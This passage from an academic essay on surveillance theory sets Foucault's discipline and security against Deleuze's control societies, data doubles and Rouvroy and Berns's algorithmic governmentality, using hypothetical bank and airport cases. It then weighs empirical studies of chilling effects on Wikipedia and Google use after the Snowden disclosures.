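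Much of this restates Foucault's 1978 account of security, in which officials could already calculate a child's risk of smallpox without examining the child. Castel found an older precedent in Morel, a mid-nineteenth-century French psychiatrist who related the frequency of mental illness to poverty, drink and bad housing and wanted the authorities to watch the groups concerned. One difference is that smallpox officials estimated the risk of a known disease, while GAMIN pooled very different facts to look for trouble in general.

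Castel's more original point is that under the new system, practitioners supply the data and the managers who control the files decide how to use them. In the older system, psychiatrists and administrators had bargained over policy almost as equals. Assessment also becomes separate from care. Under a 1975 French law on disability, which affected about two million people, an expert's diagnosis could send someone to a sheltered workshop without leading to any treatment. If Maria's bank still has a branch manager, he may know that she has just won a large contract, but he can only forward her documents.

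### Continuous adjustment in place of enclosure

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze developed ideas from his 1986 seminar on Foucault in *Postscript on Societies of Control* (1990). He wrote that disciplinary societies moved people through a series of enclosures: the family, the school, the barracks, the factory and sometimes the hospital or prison. Each had its own rules, and people started again from zero in each new one. Deleuze compares these enclosures to moulds. Control, as he describes it, works by "modulation", like a mould that keeps changing shape or a sieve whose mesh varies from point to point. His examples include merit pay that varies for each employee, training that never ends, and electronic collars that keep petty offenders at home during certain hours.

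Deleuze borrows another example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open every barrier with an electronic card. The card may be rejected on a given day or between certain hours. Nobody is locked up, and the barriers matter less than the computer that tracks where everyone is and checks whether they are allowed to be there.

Such a computer needs a valid code and very little other information about the person carrying it. Deleuze writes that individuals have become "dividuals", meaning that institutions now deal with separable pieces of data rather than with a whole person. Cameron Shackell, an information systems researcher, explains the term with credit ratings and search histories, and adds that each institution has a different dataset on the same person. Maria's bank needs her payment history and an estimate of her income, while her insurer is more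 interested in her driving record.

Deleuze also wrote that man was "no longer man enclosed, but man in debt". If the bank had offered Maria a credit line instead of refusing her, it could revise her limit and interest rate every month. A late phone bill might reduce the limit even if she had never missed a payment to the bank. Unlike a pupil, who eventually leaves school, Maria would be assessed for as long as she used the credit.

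Foucault had already described norms that change with the population. In 1990, Deleuze added that the adjustment reaches each person separately and works by granting or refusing access. In Foucault's smallpox example, officials revised a target for small children as a group, whereas a lender can change one borrower's terms without changing her neighbour's.

Deleuze is less convincing about history. He claimed that societies of control were replacing disciplinary ones, and that everyone knew the prison, the school and the factory were finished. He credited Foucault with foreseeing this. But Foucault had denied in 1978 that one mechanism of power simply succeeds another, and schools and prisons still operate thirty-six years after Deleuze's essay. Deleuze allowed that much older methods might return in modified form. In an essay of only a few pages, he gave examples and comparisons but did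 not try to measure how far the change had gone.

### The database as watcher

Other theorists kept the Panopticon but replaced the inspector with the database. In *The Mode of Information*, the historian Mark Poster (1990) wrote that electronic communication leaves the subject "multiplied by databases". He called this a "superpanopticon", because the old technical limits on surveillance no longer applied. As Lyon summarizes the argument, people help to build the superpanopticon whenever they fill in a form, give a social insurance number or pay by credit card. Their transactions create additional selves, which share their names but have none of their ambiguities. These artificial selves then affect the chances of the people whose names they share.

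Maria typed in much of the information on which the bank based its refusal, which fits Poster's account well. Files on people are not new, but a computer can match records from many places and produce a profile of her that no examiner has seen. Poster is less persuasive when he describes this kind of participation as submission to a "normalizing gaze". Maria fills in the form because she needs a van, and doing so doesn't train her in anything beyond filling in forms.

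Oscar Gandy (2021), in *The Panoptic Sort*, first published in 1993, was more interested in what businesses wanted from the data. In an Annenberg School for Communication interview about the second edition, also titled *The Panoptic Sort*, Gandy recalls that Foucault had extended the analysis of surveillance from the prison to places such as schools, and says he wanted to extend it to private corporations himself. Jensen's *Panoptic Sort* quotes a passage that defines the sort as a technology for collecting, processing and sharing information about people to control their access to goods and services. Firms identify people, assign them to classes and assess what each class is worth to the firm.

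In *Sorting the Future* (2022), the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold sees the process Gandy described as both conservative and radical. It is conservative because the models use data that reproduce existing assumptions about race, gender and class, and radical because it treats correlations as sufficient knowledge as long as the resulting predictions make money. His examples include American Express's models of its customers and the credit bureau Equifax's trade in data.

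This differs from discipline more than the name "panoptic" implies. The École Militaire ranked its pupils in order to correct them, but Maria's bank isn't trying to make her a better borrower. If it expects to lose money on her, it can turn her away or offer her a more expensive loan. The officials in Foucault's account of security also weighed costs, but they were responsible for the whole population, whereas a bank isn't responsible for the applicants it rejects. Lyon similarly argues that companies mostly want to include consumers and steer their spending, while harsher surveillance falls on people too poor to be good customers.

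In *The surveillant assemblage*, the Canadian criminologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson (2000) described surveillance as a set of separately built systems that were converging, with no single watcher, human or machine. They took the word "assemblage" from Deleuze and Guattari. The systems take information about people out of its original setting and break it into separate flows. Other organizations then recombine the flows into a "data double", a copy of the person that they can study and target. An organization makes a data double by putting back together some of the separable pieces that make up a dividual. Haggerty and Ericson also argued that the assemblage was bringing groups that had previously escaped routine surveillance under it.

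Lyon reports an early sign of this convergence in Diana Gordon's study of the US national crime database. In many states, at least a third of requests for criminal records had nothing to do with crime, and most of these concerned jobs or driving licences. Maria's refusal could come about in a similar way. A phone company recorded an unpaid bill at her old address, a credit bureau stored it, and a broker added an estimate of her household's income. The bank bought the result, but none of these organisations had decided that she should go without a van for her work as an electrician.

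Foucault's disciplinary institutions usually had someone at the top, even if their power came from the whole arrangement. Haggerty and Ericson therefore made a new claim when they argued that surveillance systems can connect without anyone in charge of them all. Researchers can check this case by case. Consumer credit in the United States fits the claim only partly, because many firms supply the data but three large bureaus hold most of the files.

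### Where the categories come from

GAMIN's designers chose in advance what counted as an unmarried or foreign mother. In *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011), Cheney-Lippold studied systems in which even membership of a category is a statistical guess. Web analytics companies inferred whether visitors were male from the sites they visited, and could revise the inference as more data arrived. If Maria spends a week reading about vans and power tools, an advertising system may class her as male, then reclassify her the following month.

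The meaning of the category can also change. For such a system, being "male" means browsing like the people it already counts as male, so the test changes as their habits do. Cheney-Lippold called this "soft biopolitics". It goes beyond the smallpox lecture, where the norms changed but groups such as children under three kept the same definition. Still, a company usually has to learn some users' sex in another way before it can infer anyone else's, so the process still starts with the ordinary category.

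The philosopher Colin Koopman studies an earlier stage, the design of the form. In *How We Became Our Data* (2019), he examines American birth certificates, personality tests and property appraisals from the early twentieth century, before electronic computers. He argues that formatting is a kind of power in its own right, because whoever decides which facts a record contains also limits what anyone can later do with it. *From Disciplinary Societies to Algorithmic Control* (2025), an article that draws on Koopman, adds that such practices help organize who people are as well as document them.

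Suppose the bank's form asks for "monthly salary" and accepts one number. Maria earns €6,000 in some months and €900 in others. If she enters an average, the bank never learns how irregular her income is, and if she enters last month's figure, the bank may classify her as poor. Either way, the form affects the decision before anyone watches, compares or scores her, and a more accurate model would receive the same number. Rotterdam's welfare model lost information in the same way by reducing caseworkers' comments to a 1 or a 0.

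Koopman's argument draws more on Foucault's 1975 writing about school files and hospital registers than on his lectures on security. Foucault treated record-keeping as one part of the examination. Koopman adds that the format of records deserves separate study because it can have effects without an examiner. Maria's €900 month slightly supports this claim.

### Does the Panopticon still help?

By 2006 the Panopticon had become the leading academic model of surveillance. In *Tear Down the Walls*, Haggerty argued for abandoning it because scholars had come to confuse the model with surveillance itself. They studied the features of surveillance that resembled Bentham's prison and neglected the rest. A post on The Society Pages points out that the model leaves out surveillance people don't know about. Maria, for example, has never heard of the data broker, so she cannot have changed her behaviour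 because of it.

Lyon had expressed doubts twelve years earlier. He agreed with the sociologist Anthony Giddens that prisons are a special case, because inmates spend all their time there while workers and customers go home. But he thought the model still fitted some places, such as a pulp mill studied by Shoshana Zuboff, where a computer system recorded the whole operation every five seconds. After a small explosion, managers could use the record to find out whether the equipment or a sleepy operator was to blame. Zuboff reported that in workplaces where employees could also see such data, they began to conform to management's standards in advance. This resembles the effect Bentham sought, and it depended on the workers knowing about the system.

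In 2010, Gilbert Caluya replied that the critics had misread Foucault, who was analysing relations of power rather than proposing a theory of watching. Petra Gehring also argues, in *The Inverted Eye* (2017), that the gaze is not central to the disciplinary techniques Foucault describes. Foucault's text supports them well, since the Panopticon's tower works whoever is in it. On this reading, a database's lack of a human watcher is no objection to the model.

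The defence doesn't cover Maria's broker, however, because the tower works only on prisoners who know about it. Haggerty's case against the Panopticon as a general model therefore holds up under a careful reading of Foucault. It is much weaker against Foucault himself, who had moved beyond the Panopticon in his 1978 lectures on security.

Some recent work gives too little weight to those lectures. *From Disciplinary Societies to Algorithmic Control* contrasts panoptic discipline with systems that predict and steer behaviour, and points out that people may learn of a score only when a lender turns them down, which fairly describes Maria's position. But it presents anticipation as a distinguishing feature of algorithmic control, although anticipating harm from calculated risks was central to Foucault's smallpox example. It also claims that algorithms alter people's choices in unprecedented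 ways, but supports this with other theorists' work rather than measurements of what people chose.

Some of the debate has since shifted to the surveillant assemblage, the model that replaced the Panopticon. In *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, Abbey and Akbari (2025) use feminist and new materialist theory, which pays close attention to bodies and physical things, to examine what the idea of the data double leaves out when it treats the observed person as pure information. The bank, for example, made its decision about a set of records, but that decision affects how Maria gets her ladders to the next job.

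## What is algorithmic governmentality?

A data double represents a particular person, even when its data come from several companies. Rouvroy and Berns argue that institutions can use newer data systems to govern people without assembling such a profile. The systems link fragments of behaviour to patterns across thousands of people, and nobody has to consider the individual.

Rouvroy and Berns (2010), in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* ("the new statistical power"), called this a quiet revolution, although they noted that some of the technology was still at the prototype stage. Their best-known definition is in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), which describes algorithmic governmentality as a rationality that rests on automatically collecting, combining and analysing very large amounts of data in order to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour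 in advance. They use "government" in Foucault's broad sense.

### From a trace to a profile

Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages, which they say blend together in practice. A hypothetical airport case illustrates them. Nadia, a nurse in Brussels, buys a one-way ticket to Montreal the evening before the flight. She takes one small bag, and her phone number is three weeks old. Her mother has gone into hospital, and Nadia doesn't know when she will be back. She has a new number because someone stole her last phone.

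The process starts with mass collection. The airline, the phone company and the border agency store these facts by default, without first deciding how to use them. Rouvroy and Berns describe such data as traces people leave behind rather than information they hand over. Each trace looks trivial, so hardly anyone objects. Each has also lost its context, since the booking records the date and the fare but not the mother's illness.

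Rouvroy later stressed how much labour this takes. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), a talk she gave in Paris in 2014 with a reply by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she says that data are never simply given. Data scientists clean them, which she says mostly means removing whatever ties them to a particular life.

The next stage is data mining, in which software searches for correlations first and derives the hypothesis from them. A traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis, for instance that drug couriers travel light, and checks it against the data. Data-mining software might find that late one-way bookings, cabin luggage and new phone numbers occur together unusually often among passengers caught with drugs, and nobody needs to know why. Rouvroy and Berns don't object to correlations as such, but they ask people to keep doubting whether a correlation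 is enough and to keep it distinct from a cause. They also think that politics, properly understood, means refusing to act on correlations alone.

In the last stage, the agency uses the profile to act in advance. Nadia matches it, so an officer takes her aside, or her online check-in fails and she never reaches the gate. Rouvroy and Berns expected more interventions like the failed check-in, in which an institution changes a person's surroundings instead of giving an order.

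Rouvroy and Berns give a commercial example. A customer looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa at €180, tries other sites for half an hour and comes back to find a fare of €230. The airline has profiled the customer as a "captive traveller" who really needs the ticket. The increase alarms the customer into buying at once instead of thinking it over. On a different computer, the fare is still €180. Rouvroy and Berns offer no measurements of real fares, so the example explains the mechanism but not how often airlines use it.

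Whatever happens to Nadia goes back into the database. If the officer finds only pyjamas in her bag, the software can use that result to refine the profile. Rouvroy and Berns conclude that a mistake can never throw such a system into crisis.

### Below and above the person

Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, calls this way of producing knowledge "data behaviourism". Its users predict what people will prefer or do without considering their motives or anything they say about themselves. Behaviourist psychologists also set inner life aside, but they ran experiments on the animal or person in front of them. Rouvroy objects partly because data mining lets institutions avoid this kind of direct encounter, whether in a laboratory, an interview or a court.

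Nadia's ticket, bag and phone number are what Rouvroy calls infra-individual data, which lie below the level of the person. None of them reveals much about her. The courier profile is supra-individual, because it comes from many people's records and describes none of them fully. Rouvroy claims that the system connects the two levels without ever requiring the person to account for herself, and so she describes algorithmic governmentality as "without subject".

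Rouvroy writes that if this government has a subject at all, it is the "statistical body", meaning the changing mass of recorded fragments and the correlations among them. In the schools Foucault described, pupils changed to fit the norm. Rouvroy and Berns argued in 2010 that this relation had reversed, because every act, regular or irregular, enters the data and can alter the norm. If a cheap airline starts selling thousands of late one-way tickets to students, such tickets will lose their association with smuggling, and the profile will change without anyone having told the students how to travel.

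This is the background to their phrase "a-normative objectivity". The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet built his social physics around the average man, who was both a description and an ideal, so anyone far from the average looked like a deviation. Data mining works without an average man and can use even the most unusual cases. It compares a passenger with a changing set of relations between measurements. The resulting norms seem to arise from reality itself, without anyone having debated them.

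Rouvroy and Berns think that people can dispute the conventions behind official statistics but have nothing similar to dispute in a profile that appears to come straight from the data. They draw on Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, who held that official statistics rest on conventions, such as an agreement about which people to count as equivalent. An unemployment rate, for example, depends on whether someone who works four hours a week counts as unemployed. People can use the rate in an argument and can also dispute the rate itself.

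For Rouvroy, it matters that nobody asks Nadia for her reasons, even if the officer lets her go after ten minutes. Rouvroy's argument depends on subjectivation, the process by which people come to see and conduct themselves as persons of a certain kind. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, she holds that people become subjects partly by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true. In the 2014 talk she mentions Louis Althusser, the French philosopher who killed his wife and never stood trial. She reads his autobiography as a meditation on losing the one occasion when he might have come to recognize himself in what he had done.

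She wants to protect the occasions on which people have to explain themselves to one another. She isn't defending the rational, self-governing individual of liberal theory, whom she considers a useful legal fiction, so the familiar objection that nobody was ever fully autonomous doesn't refute her argument.

### Law, discipline and self-management

A law against smuggling forbids Nadia to smuggle and threatens a penalty if she does. Rouvroy takes this structure from Bentham, who wrote that a law giving directions needs a second law giving people a reason to obey. The threat may deter Nadia, but she can still smuggle. If she does, a court has to hear her and interpret the rule, and the rule may change as a result. When the check-in fails, however, she has broken no rule and gets no hearing.

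Rouvroy calls this pre-emption and distinguishes it from prevention. Prevention acts on causes, for instance by relieving the debts that drive people to carry drugs. Pre-emption leaves the causes alone and arranges the surroundings so that the act can't take place. It therefore targets what people could do, including what they never would. She regards the ability to refrain or disobey as part of being an agent, and thinks law leaves this ability intact while pre-emption removes it.

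The contrast is useful, but Rouvroy overstates it when she calls pre-emption absolutely new. A locked cockpit door prevents hijacking without any data about anyone, and fences and turnstiles are far older. Profiling adds selection, so that a gate can open for one passenger and stay shut for the next. The law also permits earlier intervention than she suggests. Border officers could refuse travellers on suspicion long before data mining existed.

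Discipline, unlike algorithmic governmentality, needs an identifiable person to train. Nadia, like the welfare recipients in Rotterdam, has no model of good conduct to copy. Rouvroy and Berns say that algorithmic governmentality tolerates people who are inconsistent or immoral, as long as their traces remain usable. Rouvroy suggests that it weakens the pressure to conform, because people can't adjust to a norm they can't see.

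The contrast with neoliberalism is less clear. In Rouvroy's account, neoliberal government produces "hyper-subjects", who treat their lives as a business and constantly evaluate their performance, whereas algorithmic governmentality "does not produce any kind of subject". But in the 2014 talk she worries that people have come to value themselves by their popularity on social networks, their citation counts and other measures of the "quantified self". These people are certainly subjects in Foucault's sense, and the same industries that profile them supply these measures. She returned to the problem in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (Rouvroy, 2016), asking in the subtitle whether algorithmic governmentality radicalizes and protects capitalism and neoliberalism.

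Rouvroy and Berns also changed their minds about how far they had moved from Foucault. In 2010 they called algorithmic governmentality incommensurable with the arts of governing he had described, including liberalism. In their 2013 article, translated as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, they call it "quite close to what Foucault already had in mind" with his security apparatuses, although they add in a note that it makes new breaks within that model. The later position is easier to defend, since the officials who managed smallpox had already worked from statistical distributions without questioning anyone.

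### Has the norm gone, or is it hidden?

Nadia's border agency needed more than ticket and phone data to find its courier profile. As in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, people had to choose which outcome to predict, record past cases and decide how many people to stop. These choices involve judgements about what is suspicious or what matters, which is hard to reconcile with the word "a-normative".

Rouvroy and Berns anticipated the objection. In 2013 they wrote that they don't believe these systems arise by themselves, free of human intentions, and that even autonomous machines carry their designers' expectations and worldviews. They use "a-normative" to mean that data mining doesn't compare a case with any general norm or average. Their 2010 article had already described a form of government that hides its normative power behind apparent neutrality. On this reading, uncovering the choices behind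 a score confirms their theory.

The reply succeeds as long as they are describing an appearance, but they don't always do so. The 2013 article also states that data mining no longer rests on any convention. Rotterdam's labels rested on the convention of counting honest mistakes together with fraud, and the city's council could have argued about it, as people argue about unemployment figures. The 2010 article refers to devices that interpret data by criteria of normality and desirability, which somebody has to supply.

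Their account of errors has a similar problem. They claim that false positives never count as failures in systems meant to prevent fraud, crime or terrorism, because the aim is to miss no true case, however many false alarms that takes. Taken literally, this would require the agency to stop every passenger, since that is the only sure way to miss nobody. No airport could work like that, so the agency must decide how many innocent travellers it is willing to stop for each courier it catches.

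The 2010 article also made a prediction that has held up badly, that collective protest would become unthinkable because profiles would cut across familiar categories such as gender and ethnicity. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's model showed that it ranked women and people with poor Dutch higher, and readers easily recognized these groups. Rouvroy and Berns were right that a single recipient could not have seen this from her own letter, as the reporters needed the model's code and thousands of records to find it.

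### One theory for many systems

Rouvroy applies the theory to biometrics, intelligent video surveillance, recommendation systems and "smart" environments, and the 2013 article adds credit, surgery and insurance. These applications have too little in common for the theory to fit them all. A shopper can ignore a recommended book in a way that a passenger cannot ignore a closed gate. Many of the systems also depend on an outcome that someone chose and labelled, so they don't match the theory's description of software that searches unsorted data without a hypothesis.

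Some of Rouvroy's evidence concerns plans. In the 2014 talk, she cites European projects to replace a customs officer's judgement with automatic detection, and an Amazon patent for dispatching goods before the customer has finished ordering. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ greatly from what the company does.

The claim that nobody calls Nadia to account is only partly true of the airport case. It holds for her selection, and for a check-in that fails without a reason, but an officer who takes her aside will probably ask why she is travelling. She will tell him about her mother, and so give an account of herself to a person who can believe her. Rouvroy's point still partly holds, because Nadia has to answer a suspicion without knowing its grounds. She might spend ten minutes explaining the small bag when the phone number had raised her score.

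In *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), Claudia Aradau, who works on international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who works on computing and the humanities, criticize the theory by looking at how algorithms are used in practice. They place Rouvroy and Berns among critics who treat the power of algorithms mainly as domination and as the end of politics, and they want to avoid such "narratives of loss". They see governing with algorithms as ordinary work, spread over many small steps and disputed throughout.

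Their method is to follow public controversies, which they call scenes. In one, they trace a predictive policing algorithm from the company CivicScape through its workflow, where each small change in how the data represent a city might alter the result. Another concerns some 4,000 Google employees who petitioned against the company's work on military AI. They also discuss SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that wrongly identified the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan as a suspected terrorist. His case was later the subject of legal action over the targeting of journalists.

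This is good evidence that algorithmic systems have not ended politics, but weaker evidence against what Rouvroy says about the systems themselves. She argues that resistance has to come from outside because profiling contains no moment at which anyone can object. The Google petition fits that description, since it came from employees rather than people a system had classified. So does SKYNET, in a way, because outsiders know some of its details only through the documents Edward Snowden leaked. Choosing to study controversies also guarantees that the researcher will find dispute. A hundred thousand passengers who never learn that they have a score don't create a controversy to study.

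Still, Aradau and Blanke's approach explains the Dutch cases better. Amsterdam's benefit recipients changed the list of variables by objecting to it, so there was some politics, if only a small amount, in the design process. Rouvroy and Berns's theory barely accounts for this. Rouvroy was still linking algorithmic governmentality to the end of politics in her 2020 *Green European Journal* article, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*.

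### Does it matter whether the predictions are right?

Rouvroy says it is "not really crucial" to her whether the algorithms produce valid predictions. She wants to know which efforts of judgement and interpretation people give up when they rely on systems that appear to work, and what they lose as a result. She and Berns took the same position in 2010, writing that it would change nothing if the objectivity of these systems turned out to be an illusion.

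Many predictions about people's lives seem to have been poor. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, gathered between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organizers scored the entries on families whose results they had held back. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and only about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

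The result is evidence against the belief that enough data about a person will reveal their future, but it has limits. The teams worked in 2017 with survey answers from a few thousand families, and machine-learning methods have advanced a great deal since. The result may not apply to a company with daily records of what millions of customers do. An agency may also need less accuracy than the Challenge required. To do better than random searches, it only has to find a group of passengers with a somewhat higher share of smugglers than average.

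*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, turns such findings into a general argument. It examines the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and to make decisions about them on that basis. Developers defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The four computer and information scientists examined eight of them, including a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and found the same flaws in each. For example, the data often record a poor substitute for the outcome officials care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. The future is also hard to predict, and even a good prediction doesn't show which intervention would help. They conclude that such systems fail by their developers' own standards.

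Rouvroy objects to the standards. She would still object to a customs system that caught every courier, because no one would ask travellers anything any more. Better predictions would therefore answer much of the case made by Wang and colleagues, but little of hers.

Rouvroy is right that a prediction can have effects without being accurate. Aradau and Blanke cite reports concluding that the Chicago police's predictive software "didn't work", yet police forces kept buying such products and new companies entered the market. Rouvroy suggests that one reason officials defer to a score is to avoid blame. If a judge releases a prisoner against the system's advice and the prisoner reoffends, the judge is personally responsible. Following the advice lets the judge point to the system, even if the advice is bad.

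But much of the theory depends on accurate prediction. Rouvroy and Berns write that this form of government structures the possible and carries a "memory of the future". An agency that can't tell couriers from nurses can't govern what Nadia could do. It can delay her, search her or make her miss the flight. That is real power, but of an old-fashioned kind, closer to arbitrary policing than to pre-empting her future. If predictions are weak, the argument that people no longer have to listen, judge or take responsibility still holds, but the claim about governing potential conduct mostly fails.

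Accuracy is also harder to set aside because institutions can sometimes measure it. Rouvroy remarks in a note that the proportion of false positives in a pre-emptive system will be impossible to assess. This is true if the agency refuses people boarding, since no one will learn what they would have carried. But if officers search them instead, each search shows whether the profile was right about that person, and searches of randomly chosen passengers would reveal how many couriers the profile misses. Rotterdam had random checks of this kind. Whether an institution can know its own error rate thus depends on how it acts on the profile, and people can demand that it act in a way that lets the errors be measured.

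Accurate predictions would make Rouvroy's central worry more serious. Suppose that 95 of every 100 passengers whom the agency turns away would have carried drugs. The other five can complain that they were wrongly turned away, which any critic would recognize. Rouvroy is also concerned about the 95, who lose the chance to change their minds at the gate. Many people will think this a small loss compared with the harm prevented, so the airport is probably her least persuasive case. Her argument is more persuasive for acts that a decent society might later permit, where someone has to break the rule before a court or parliament will reconsider it.

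Rouvroy had said in her talk that some things, such as pity, cannot be digitized. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitized, and that the question is whether it can also be reduced to calculation. He saw a law as a promise about how people want the world to be, which no record of how the world is can replace. A perfect forecast of smuggling would not settle what officers may do to someone who has not yet smuggled anything. He also predicted that algorithmic governmentality "can only lead to failure" because such processes destroy themselves, but he gave little evidence for that in the discussion.

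Rouvroy's best example of harm from a correct prediction comes from insurance. Life insurers could search online forums for people seeking help with domestic violence and charge them more or refuse to cover them. The calculation might be sound, since these people do face a higher risk of dying early. If insurers can't identify them, everyone shares the cost, as Rouvroy thinks they should. In this case, more accurate predictions make the injustice worse, so it matters a great deal whether the algorithm works.

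## Do people conform when they know they are watched or scored?

Foucault's account of discipline and Rouvroy's account of profiling lead to opposite predictions about conformity. If Bentham's principle holds outside the prison, people who know they may be watched, and know what is expected of them, should correct themselves even when nobody is looking. Rouvroy expects profiling to lower this pressure, because people can't adjust to a norm they can't see.

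Neither theory predicts that a score will change the conduct of someone who has never heard of it, and both allow that people respond to a published rule with a penalty. The theories differ over someone who knows that a system is sorting people but doesn't know how. A delivery rider whose app ranks riders by a secret formula might stop trying to improve their rank, as Rouvroy's argument implies, or might become careful about everything.

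### Reading Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining users' data from nine technology companies. According to the leaked slides, Google had been part of it since January 2009, so the surveillance was already years old when the leaks made many more people aware of it.

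The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used this moment to look for a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being observed. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, identified 48 English Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that matched the terrorism keywords on a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled about 81 million. He also asked 415 internet users to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62.

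His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after:

views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the event, 0 before) + d × (months since the event) + error

Here *b* is the trend before the disclosures, *c* the jump or drop when they appear, and *d* the change in trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make *c* negative, and a lasting one should make *d* negative too.

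The estimated drop was 853,586 views, almost 30 per cent of the total for May 2013. But the article on Hamas distorted the figures, because its readership soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the drop was 540,318 views, or just under 20 per cent. Excluding the article also made the effect look lasting, since traffic then went from rising by about 30,000 views a month to falling by about 33,000, instead of continuing to rise slowly after the drop. There are good reasons to exclude it, but the evidence of a lasting effect is fragile because it depends on one article out of 48.

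Penney then compared the 31 most privacy-sensitive articles with 25 about security agencies, which he expected people to read without worry. Views of the privacy-sensitive articles immediately fell by over a quarter, while views of the others hardly changed.

### The dispute over the Wikipedia figures

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. The US Department of Justice asked a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review the study, so the two experts were working for opposing sides. Salzberg (2019) objected in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly readership before May 2013, and only two in that month. The disclosures couldn't have caused declines that had already begun.

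This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a peak may be a single unusual month. Suppose an article normally gets 10,000 views a month, gets 30,000 during a news event in 2012, and settles at 8,000 from June 2013. Its views peaked in 2012, but its ordinary readership fell by a fifth in June 2013. Salzberg also complained that only half the monthly totals fell inside the model's 95 per cent confidence interval. If the interval describes uncertainty about the trend line, as such bands usually do, it shouldn't be expected to contain 95 per cent of the monthly totals.

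His objection to the break date is more serious. The model assumes one change in June 2013 instead of estimating the timing of changes from the data, so an earlier decline can look like a June effect. Total views, excluding Hamas, peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Readers might have looked up terrorism after the attack and then lost interest.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that studies of this kind normally add articles together, and that the four Salzberg had concentrated on, about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were among the least sensitive. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June and then fell. However, the news of April 2013 would also have drawn readers to these topics. The Boston attackers used homemade bombs,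 and two days later ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer plant in Texas. The ammonium nitrate article had 138,363 views that month. Penney replaced this figure with the average of March and May, about 49,000, and still found a drop in June, but the replacement doesn't remove the effect of any interest that lingered into May.

Penney also compared models with breaks in March, April, May and June, and argued that the comparison disproved the Boston explanation. But even if the June model clearly fit best, that would date the change without establishing its cause. Salzberg's longer data, which run to 2018 with a gap, showed no lasting decline from the earlier level. A temporary chilling effect in 2013 remains plausible, and the comparison articles are the best evidence for it, but the claim of a long-term effect is much weaker.

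### Searching Google

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of personally embarrassing topics, and Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get the user into trouble with the government or with a friend.

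Marthews and Tucker compared searches for sensitive and less sensitive terms before and after 6 June, allowing for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and week-to-week changes. Searches for terms more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's index, whose average was 13, and by over three points in the United States. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall fall as roughly 10 per cent. Searches for terms likely to cause trouble with a friend fell only outside the United States. The same analysis showed no effect for June 2012, when nothing relevant had happened, so an ordinary summer decline is an unlikely explanation.

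The ratings make the result harder to interpret. The average score for government trouble was only 1.55 out of 5, so a term could count as high-risk even though most raters thought it fairly safe. Google also supplies relative figures rather than numbers of searches. The change was real but small, and the StatsChat post *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), responding to reports about an earlier version of the study, called the idea that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

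People may also have taken their sensitive searches elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker reply that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. But if one Google search in a thousand is sensitive, that traffic is four times the volume of all sensitive Google searches, so the figure doesn't rule out such a move.

Other evidence suggests that few people made much effort to protect their privacy. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, tracked American web use until January 2014 and found that interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to its old level or below. Use of Tor, which conceals a user's location and browsing, grew by up to 10 per cent, but only in the third to fifth weeks. The birth of Prince George in July 2013 attracted far more searches than PRISM. Preibusch measured whether people sought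 information about privacy or protected themselves, while the studies by Penney and by Marthews and Tucker measured whether they avoided sensitive topics. All three results can be true, since leaving an article unread takes less effort than installing Tor.

In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 22 per cent of American adults said that they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the disclosures. Researchers can ask survey respondents for their reasons, though respondents may misremember or exaggerate what they did. Traffic figures record behaviour but not motives, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a frightened reader from one who lost interest or went to a library. Because the news reached everyone at once, there was also no comparable group of users who remained unaware of it.

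### Fear of punishment or pressure to fit in?

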